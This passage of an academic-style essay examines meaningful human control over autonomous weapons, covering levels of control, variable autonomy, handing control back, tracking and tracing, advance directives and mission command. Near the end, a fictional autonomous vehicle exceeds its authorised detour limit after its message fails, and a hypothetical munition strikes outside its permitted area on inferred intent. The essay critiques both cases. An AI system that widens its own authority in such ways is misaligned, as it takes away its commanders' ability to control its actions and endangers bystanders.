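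The "then" part of each rule names the level of control. Level 3 may be enough when staff chose the target during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 is also the minimum for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, so that someone can check whether the soldiers are wounded or surrendering. Level 4 may be acceptable for purely defensive systems. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm are harder to predict, which counts heavily in favour of levels 1 and 2.

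Level 5 is acceptable only if the limits on space and time are so tight that every targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate this with two uses of fire-and-forget missiles. In the first, an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard this as level 1 because the operator chose those tanks. In the second, the British Brimstone missile can search a "kill box" that the operator has marked out and attack what it finds there. The missile can't loiter, so the operator must already believe that the box contains targets, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still would not permit this use because the missile makes the final choice of target.

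The early Brimstone missile could only select targets on its own, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as a sign that even the armed forces using such weapons have doubts about offensive autonomy. But it is weak evidence for a general rule, because one campaign's rules of engagement may not suit a tank battle in open country.

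### Three cases

The table applies the model to three attacks. The permitted levels assume that states have agreed to the relevant exceptions.

| Case | Facts that decide the result | Lowest level permitted | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun defends the crew against missiles | Purely defensive; the targets are munitions | 4 | Using the gun to attack the launch site: 1 or 2 |
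| A drone searches an empty desert for armoured vehicles | Crews inside the vehicles; nobody chose them beforehand; no civilians | 3, but 1 or 2 if loitering makes the drone too unpredictable | Herders entering the area: 1 or 2 |
| A drone attacks fighters it finds in a town | People as targets; nobody chose them beforehand; civilians nearby | 1 or 2 | A target that staff chose and located in advance: possibly 3 |

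The ship is the hardest case for the theory. Amoroso and Tamburrini reworded Sharkey's fourth level, replacing a "restricted time to veto" with a supervisor who can override the weapon and abort the attack. When a missile is a few seconds away, the supervisor still has little time to do this, though the new wording sounds safer. They concede in a footnote that some attacks may be too fast for a human to follow, and suggest special rules for them, with displays that use colour to show how closely an object resembles known projectiles. Such a display would help a crew with time to look at it, but the crew would still be relying on the classifier's output, which was part of the trouble with Patriot. In the fastest attacks the supervisor can't act as a fail-safe, so the exception seems to rest more on military need than on the three purposes.

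In the desert, the absence of civilians favours level 3 and loitering favours more human control, but the model has no method for weighing the two. The choice between levels 2 and 3 may make little practical difference. If the drone finds a single tank, the list of possible targets has one entry, and the operator does much the same thing at either level. Only level 1 would clearly require a fresh look at the tank and its surroundings.

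The result for the town is clear as long as the drone is looking for targets of opportunity. The exception for planned targets is looser because it has no condition about civilians. An operator could use level 3 to attack a headquarters in the middle of a town, after confirming that nothing had changed since staff chose the target. This is defensible if "nothing had changed" also covers the civilians nearby, and a treaty should state that it does.

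*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes replacing the levels with a score. It rates a state on five items: how well it understands a weapon, how well it can predict the weapon's behaviour, how well it can override the weapon, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon's decisions afterwards. The required score depends on the target. Scores are easy to compare, but the paper found no published evidence for how to weight the items. A high total can also hide a low score on an essential item. With equal weights, a weapon with full marks for understanding, prediction and audit scores 60 percent even if nobody can stop it. Drafters would need to set a minimum for each item as well as for the total.

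### Changing the level during a mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules set a level of control for each use of a weapon, but in a system with variable autonomy, the level can change while the system is running, anywhere between full remote control and full autonomy. In *Let Me Take Over* (2021), Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues proposed variable autonomy as a way to secure meaningful human control over AI systems in general. A drone might fly to the desert by itself, suggest vehicles there as targets to an operator, and give the operator full control as it approaches a village.

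Designers of a system with variable autonomy have to decide which functions can pass between people and the machine, who may transfer them, when and why. Methnani and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people have to define everyone's role in advance and investigators can later find out who was responsible. Their example is Apple's credit card, where representatives could not explain why some women received much lower credit limits than their husbands. Under variable autonomy, a person with access to the reasons for a disputed limit would have taken over the decision. But the example supports clear roles better than it supports changing the level of control in combat, because a customer can appeal against a credit limit, while no appeal can help someone killed in a mistaken strike.

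Either the operator or the system can change the level of control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that operators generally perform better and have a lower workload when they set the level themselves, partly because they can prepare for the change, though there are few studies. Operators may also be too busy to change the level when it matters. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings, found that automation that adapts reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety.

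American fighter aircraft already have a system that automatically takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving multiple lives. This task is unusually easy to automate because instruments can measure height and speed, and almost any pilot would want to avoid a crash. A weapon has no comparable instrument for detecting that an attack has become legally doubtful.

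In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) describe a robot that would have to make such a judgement. It classifies each situation as morally sensitive or not, passes the sensitive decisions to a human and makes the rest itself. The human can take back any decision. The worst error occurs when the robot treats a sensitive situation as routine and an overloaded or inattentive human fails to notice. A drone that consulted its operator only when it detected civilians would have the same weakness, since it would not consult the operator if it mistook a family for a patrol. The weapon Margulies proposed, which requests human review in riskier settings, would also have this weakness.

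Varying the level of control also creates a problem when communications fail. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that a person steers while the link holds and that becomes more autonomous when it fails. This is sensible for finding survivors, but in a weapon it would let the enemy reduce human control by jamming the signal. An attack could go from level 3 to level 5 without anyone on the attacking side choosing this. A treaty with varying levels would therefore need a rule that losing the link never reduces human control. If the operator had not yet chosen or approved a target when the link failed, the weapon would have to hold fire.

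### Handing control back

Raising the level of human control during a mission requires someone to take over, often at short notice. Reliable automation leaves its supervisors less ready to do this, as the Patriot crews showed. The National Academies report that periods of manual work help operators keep their skills and stay engaged, but these periods are hard to schedule in combat because the enemy decides when to attack.

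Most of the detailed measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on drivers who have to take over from an automated system. In an analysis of 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers usually took much longer than the rest. A fixed allowance based on the average would give these drivers too little time, but with a very long one, drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer.

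These times end at the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, which may come well before the driver resolves the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing further to avoid a collision. Other researchers found that stable control was almost impossible to regain in some cases and recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver.

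Suppose the drone in the earlier target-lock example hands control to its operator 36 seconds before impact. An operator who needs 3 seconds to take over has 33 left to judge the target, while one who needs 20 has 16. Weapon operators may be faster or slower than drivers, but their first movement of the controls also comes before the legal judgement. A drone can avoid the problem by circling until the operator is ready, much as the car can stop, but the ship's gun can't wait because the missile may hit the ship.

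Both sides also have to know who is in control. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, calls for a record of every transfer of control, covering who or what had control, when this changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient accepted. Without an explicit transfer, each party may expect the other to act. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in April 2003 was not thinking of the batteries' automatic mode. A requirement to confirm the current mode before giving the order might have prevented the mistake, whereas a log would only have recorded it.

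### Applying the rules in war

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, states classify weapons and uses in advance, but a commander still has to decide whether a particular desert is empty today. They would have a person confirm that there are no civilians before the approval exception applies. They also point to a precedent in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which bans air-delivered incendiary attacks on any military objective within a concentration of civilians. That rule also relies on commanders to classify the area correctly. But the incentives differ, because under their model a commander who calls the desert empty gets to use a quicker procedure. The strict default offers a remedy if the army has to prove that the area is empty. Without recent evidence, the operator would have to work at level 1 or 2.

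The situation may also change after launch. If herders drive into the desert an hour into the search, an operator at level 3 might notice them before approving a strike, but the condition that allowed level 3 would no longer hold. Neither of Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 papers contains a rule for changing level during a mission. Their treatment of loitering partly addresses this by pushing towards stricter control from the start, because conditions can change quickly. Drafters could go further and require the level suited to the most demanding situation reasonably likely to arise. They could also require the weapon to break off when a condition of its exception fails, provided someone can notice the failure.

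Exceptions may also spread. Directive 3000.09 already exempts from senior review some systems that defend uncrewed craft, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's example covers only sites and vehicles with people in them. Ukraine, or any army facing heavy jamming, would have a strong reason to request another exception for weapons that search for targets without a communications link. Amoroso and Tamburrini's safeguard is that states must agree on each exception. If agreement required consensus, as it does in the CCW, a single state could block dangerous exceptions but also sensible ones, such as one for missile defence. Armies might then stretch the exceptions they had, for example by describing a strike on a distant launcher as defensive.

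Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that negotiable exceptions would make a treaty more acceptable to states that rely on systems such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and Mantis. Such exceptions would answer one common objection to human control requirements, but they would not satisfy the United States, which opposes fixed thresholds in general.

So that others can check compliance, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states tell one another which weapons they want to use below the default and which exception they rely on. They would also adopt Gubrud and Altmann's engagement records, which a treaty organisation could request when there was enough evidence of an illegal autonomous attack. These records could also show whether an operator approved a single proposal or chose from several. Level 4 is much harder to check, because a supervisor would leave the abort button untouched whether they had judged every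 strike to be sound or had fallen asleep. Inspectors would also need images from the time to test a claim that an area was empty, and an army may refuse to release them. But a declaration made in advance gives outsiders a specific claim they can disprove. If a state has declared a gun for use only against missiles and shells, a log showing that it fired automatically at a lorry would establish a violation.

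## Control defined by reasons, responsibility and command

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules vary the human role with the situation, but most of them still prescribe an act, such as choosing a target or standing ready to abort an attack. Other definitions of control don't prescribe a particular act. Some philosophers define control by whether a weapon responds to the right reasons and whether somebody understands it well enough to be held responsible for it. Some military researchers would replace the word "control" with "command".

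In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to develop a philosophical theory of meaningful human control, which the concept had lacked. They agreed that a person can be in the loop without being in control, and added that such a person may be able to influence only the less important parts of an attack.

### From free will to weapons

Their theory comes from the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts.

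The first part is that the process that produces a decision must respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help, and agrees that going out is right but cannot do it, lacks this kind of control. The second part is that the process must be the person's own, which means roughly that they accept it as their way of deciding and know that others may blame them for the results. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, can still be blamed for the outcome. A brainwashed person may meet the first condition but fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

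Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, so they turn each part of guidance control into a condition that the weapon and the people around it must meet.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition for meaningful human control is tracking, which requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They borrowed the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. A weapon that tracks therefore hits the right thing and would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but that researchers found was detecting snow in the background. Tracking does not have to be perfect,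 and they accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The choice that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm, as when a driver who causes a crash while drunk is to blame for having decided to drink.

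The same person has to meet both tests. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits exactly but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Tracing then fails, even though nobody means any harm and somebody knows every relevant fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such a person in place before the attack, because only someone who both sees the danger and feels answerable for it is likely to prevent it.

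### Two strikes on a radar

An invented example shows how much these conditions differ from an approval rule. A munition uses a camera to recognise enemy radars. In nearly all its training pictures the radars were under camouflage netting, so the software has learned to detect netting rather than radars. It finds a radar under a net and sends the operator a blurred image marked "match". The operator approves the strike, and the munition destroys a real enemy radar.

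Tracking fails here even though the result was right. The munition would also have proposed an ambulance under a net as a target, and the operator, who had no other information, would probably have approved it. Tracing fails as well if the programmers knew about the netting but left the munition's use to the army, and the operator and commander believed the match without question.

A second munition has no data link, so nobody can approve its strike, but the strike can still meet both conditions. The munition's engineers tested it against netting, decoys and civilian radars. The commander has studied the results, has images from that morning showing an empty ridge, and limits the search to that ridge and to ten minutes. If the munition finds no clear match, it disables itself. The commander has accepted responsibility for whatever it hits. If there had been no radar, the munition would almost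 certainly have struck nothing, and if there had been a clinic on the ridge, the commander would not have launched it.

The munition cannot recognise a clinic, but it can still be under meaningful control because the conditions apply to the people, the machine and the surroundings together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a separate lane. Limiting the munition to a short search of an empty ridge similarly makes it less likely to encounter people or buildings it cannot recognise. But a family could still walk onto the ridge during those ten minutes, and nothing in the system would respond. A commander might reasonably accept that risk for ten minutes but not for a day.

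Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) illustrates the same interval with an archer. An expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, but nobody can call the arrow back. If a child walks into the targeted building after launch, a projectile that could detect the child and abort would respond to a reason that an arrow cannot. More autonomy can therefore improve tracking, provided the software recognises the child. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that robots could make such distinctions on a crowded, changing battlefield, and concluded that a robot that decided to attack there without supervision would be outside meaningful control.

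They also disagreed with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. They accepted that nobody has to decide just before the strike, much as Ekelhof's account of targeting suggests. But a procedure can require a general to understand a weapon without making that understanding possible. The general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it in time. Roff's view of control as processes and rules has the same problem, and tracking and tracing at least provide a test of whether the processes have worked.

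### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open who these people are. They could be operators, designers or legislators. If the legislators want no strikes near hospitals and the commander wants to hit a target beside one, a munition that does not strike the target tracks the legislators' reasons but not the commander's.

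They apply the conditions to a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack. In their view, the attack satisfies both conditions because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander is plainly to blame. On this account, meaningful control is necessary for a decent attack but does not guarantee one. But campaigners adopted the phrase partly to protect civilians, and a treaty that relied on it alone would not prohibit this attack.

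Veluwenkamp (2022) traced this result to an ambiguity between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain and wants to stay dry has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Drug addicts respond well to their cravings but lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

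On the normative reading, the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition because the presence of civilians counts against it, whatever the commander wants. The other reading gives the opposite result, so anyone who put tracking into a treaty would have to choose between the two. The normative reading fits humanitarian law much better, but it requires someone to establish what the facts demand, which is hardest for proportionality.

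Reasons also differ in how far they are from the act. Veluwenkamp discusses a car that steers right because its driver wants to leave the highway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a system can track the nearest reasons perfectly but fail to track the distant ones. For example, better target recognition would not stop a munition from hitting its operator's intended radar an hour after headquarters called off the air raid that made the radar worth destroying.

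Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns blame. In some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If the family on the ridge gives everyone the same reason not to strike, then a weapon's failure to respond to the family does not show whether the commander, the operator or the programmer is to blame. A defender of the account could reject those moral theories, or return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the account. Veluwenkamp thinks it more plausible to let tracing alone settle who is responsible. This seems right for weapons and loses little, since a commander can be, and often should be, fully answerable for a weapon that tracks reasons badly.

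### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to design a system from. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four more practical properties from them in *Meaningful human control*, using self-driving cars and hiring software as examples. The table applies each property to a radar-hunting munition and adds something testers might measure.

| Property | In the munition's case | What testers could measure |
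|---|---|---|
| People define where the system can work and where it morally ought to, and it stays within those bounds | Military radars on an uninhabited ridge | How often it leaves the area or selects anything else |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The commander knows that netting can confuse the software | How well commanders predict its choices in trials |
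| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Whoever answers for the strike can redraw the area or cancel the launch | How often, and how fast, attempts to do so succeed |
| The machine's actions link to decisions by people aware of their responsibility | A log connects the strike to whoever set the profile and the area | The share of strikes that investigators can link to a named decision |

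Under the third property, people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. By that standard, the Army board that recommended a reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown assigned the officer more responsibility than the situation allowed.

Each of these numbers would be useful, but none of them establishes how much of a property is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that the properties come in degrees. A system must have all four to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but even that may not be sufficient. Deciding how much of each is enough would take a qualitative study of the particular case. The moral half of the first property is especially hard to measure, since a log can record that the munition stayed on the ridge but not whether the ridge was an acceptable place to send it. The link in the fourth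 property is the easiest to check, but a person's name in a log is weak evidence that they felt responsible.

Researchers have begun to measure meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combined measurements of driving behaviour with questionnaires to compare cars in which the driver and the automation steer together with cars in which they take turns. Using both kinds of evidence is sensible, because people can feel in control when they are not. A Patriot operator who trusted the system, for example, might have reported feeling in control on a questionnaire. The Responsibility Quantification model has the opposite limitation to a questionnaire, since it calculates a person's influence on the outcome but leaves out their understanding.

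*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* maps its five scores onto the same theory. It assigns understanding and prediction to tracking and audit to tracing, and gives the most weight to the ability to override the weapon. These scores fit the theory poorly. Someone could predict with complete accuracy that a weapon will mistake ambulances for radars, but the weapon would still not be tracking any good reason. The heavy weight on override also makes control depend again on a specific human act, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had deliberately left out.

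### Orders signed in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from the more practical problem that people cannot follow a large swarm in real time, or a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds. They also cannot stay alert for months while an underwater drone crosses an ocean. Devitt proposes doing the thinking beforehand and recording it in an "advance control directive".

The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would prepare a directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person can follow each decision. The weapon would then act within the directive while out of contact, and send its records when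 contact resumes.

Devitt suggests nine entries for the directive and leaves the details to each state. The commander describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the authorised missions and the legal framework. The directive also states the commander's goals, values and willingness to take risks. It sets out who is responsible for what, separating functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. The remaining entries cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records needed for a later review.

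Such a document could assign responsibility quite precisely. Suppose the munition strikes a weather radar at an airport. If the directive warned that the software confuses weather radars with military ones, and the commander left the airport inside the search area, the commander is to blame. The answer changes if the manufacturer hid the test results, because in Devitt's account moral responsibility requires a free decision, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act, and a commander who received only selected facts did not decide freely enough. The commander who signs needs intimate knowledge of the system, while more senior officers need a good summary and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

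A directive would fill a gap in the American system, where senior officials review a type of weapon but need not review each mission. Devitt claims only that a justified use of autonomous weapons should have a directive, not that any particular use is justified.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is less encouraging than it sounds. Advance care directives helped some patients, including people with dementia, but considerable evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to a few functions and will not change its mind. That addresses the machine's behaviour but not the changing circumstances, which were the greater problem in medicine and are at least as serious in war. Devitt's own example from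 the Falklands War supports this objection, since a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green.

The analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient's directive covers their own body, while the people under the munition's flight path have not consented to anything. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders do not risk their own lives, and answers that they still risk legal liability and lasting moral distress. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but they cannot replace the consent that makes a patient's directive legitimate. A military directive must get its legitimacy from the law of war, and it can only help to show that someone applied that law.

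Devitt also expects armies to build up a library of directives and update them, so that later ones take less work. Reusing directives does save work, but it also makes it tempting to sign an old one after changing only the date.

### Mission command for machines

In their chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass (2026) use Devitt's term with a different meaning. They understand control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a "micro-management approach" to them. They repeat the objections about jamming and speed, and find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then hold them back.

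Their alternative is mission command, which grew out of Prussian army practice and is now NATO's official philosophy of command. A commander explains what the mission should achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates work out how to do it. They may use their initiative as long as they serve the commander's intent.

They illustrate this with a fictional rescue. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander turns to an autonomous ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. The fastest is exposed, and the safest is slow and steep. The commander chooses the third, a partly covered route between the two. The vehicle is to put concealment before speed, report any unusual risk of detection, and notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5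 percent to the journey.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. This is within its limits, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's intent was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

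Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which mission command principles apply to machines.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in the vehicle, but it cannot trust anyone |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | It has a working model of the mission and its limits |
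| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent guides and limits its choices |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | It can work from goals and constraints without a fixed method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | It solves the problem of the blocked track |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate and compare risks |

Four answers have become more favourable, partly because of recent progress in AI and partly because of the story. But the vehicle succeeds because the story's writers made it succeed, so the rescue illustrates the principles without testing them. The "yes" for shared understanding is particularly generous, since Hepworth and colleagues themselves observe that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in research on the subject. The vehicle also has nothing to lose, so its calculating a risk falls short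 of accepting one.

The charge of micro-management is fair against some proposals, such as Gubrud and Altmann's treaty and ICRAC's three conditions. It does not apply to the tracking and tracing conditions, which a system can meet with nobody watching, or to the limits on area and duration in the UN's drafts. Hepworth and colleagues also want machines to stay within certified bounds. In their example, until the fallen tree, the commander acts much as Article 36 and the ICRC would want.

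### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

The two versions of command differ over the detour. Under Devitt's directive, the machine can take only actions that people have authorised, so someone must have anticipated blocked tracks. In the rescue, the machine relaxes one of its orders because it infers that the commander would want it to.

For an ambulance this is probably the right choice, since the soldier could die if it stopped. A munition with the same freedom might have permission to search one ridge, lose its link and detect a radar 700 metres outside the boundary. It would strike, because the commander's intent was to destroy the enemy's air defences. The UN's December 2025 draft tried to prevent this kind of change. The commander's later approval would not help anyone hit while standing beside the radar. A weapon could still be left to choose its flight path or hold fire, but letting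 it widen its own targets or area is much harder to defend.

Armies give human subordinates this freedom partly because a lieutenant, unlike a machine, can recognise and refuse an unlawful order, and can go to prison for a massacre. The law on command responsibility applies to commanders whose subordinates can commit crimes, so a court would have to treat a machine's commander as the user of a weapon.

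Hepworth and colleagues maintain that a chain of responsible people always exists behind a machine. They also hold the military unit accountable as a whole, and would let a machine divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. Each of these proposals makes the tracing condition harder to satisfy. A unit may be accountable even though no individual in it understands what the third machine in a chain of delegation will do.

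They also warn that soldiers may mistake a machine for a comrade. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, and the soldiers start to treat it like the platoon's dog. Yet they propose giving each robot the equivalent of a rank to show what it is fit to do. They say this is not meant to humanise the machines, but soldiers used to taking rank seriously may humanise them anyway.

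### Whether a court could apply these definitions

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe meaningful human control as still mainly an academic idea, outside existing humanitarian law and too unclear to use directly in legislation. Command has a firmer legal basis, because the law already requires armed forces to be under responsible command. Devitt cites a legal study by Rain Liivoja and colleagues, who argue that a device is under command if an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour, even from far away or long before. A court could apply this standard, but it is a low one. Almost every munition has an identifiable person who launched it, including the one that was actually detecting netting.

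Tracking is more demanding and much harder to prove. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon's responsiveness should be demonstrable and verifiable, but responsiveness depends on what the weapon would have done in other circumstances, which wreckage cannot show. Investigators would need the unencrypted software so that they could rerun it with an ambulance under the net. States could agree to keep a sealed copy for investigations, much as Gubrud and Altmann proposed for engagement records, but they would also have to agree on which altered scenarios count.

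Tracing depends on what a person understood. Courts regularly judge knowledge and intention, and the law could make this easier by requiring evidence in advance. Devitt suggests testing commanders on skills such as reasoning about probabilities. A treaty could require a signed directive, a recent test result and a record of the information the commander received. An inspector could check all three, and an army that launched without them would be in breach even if every strike was lawful. It would be far harder to convict a commander who had passed the test and signed the directive but never read the page about netting.
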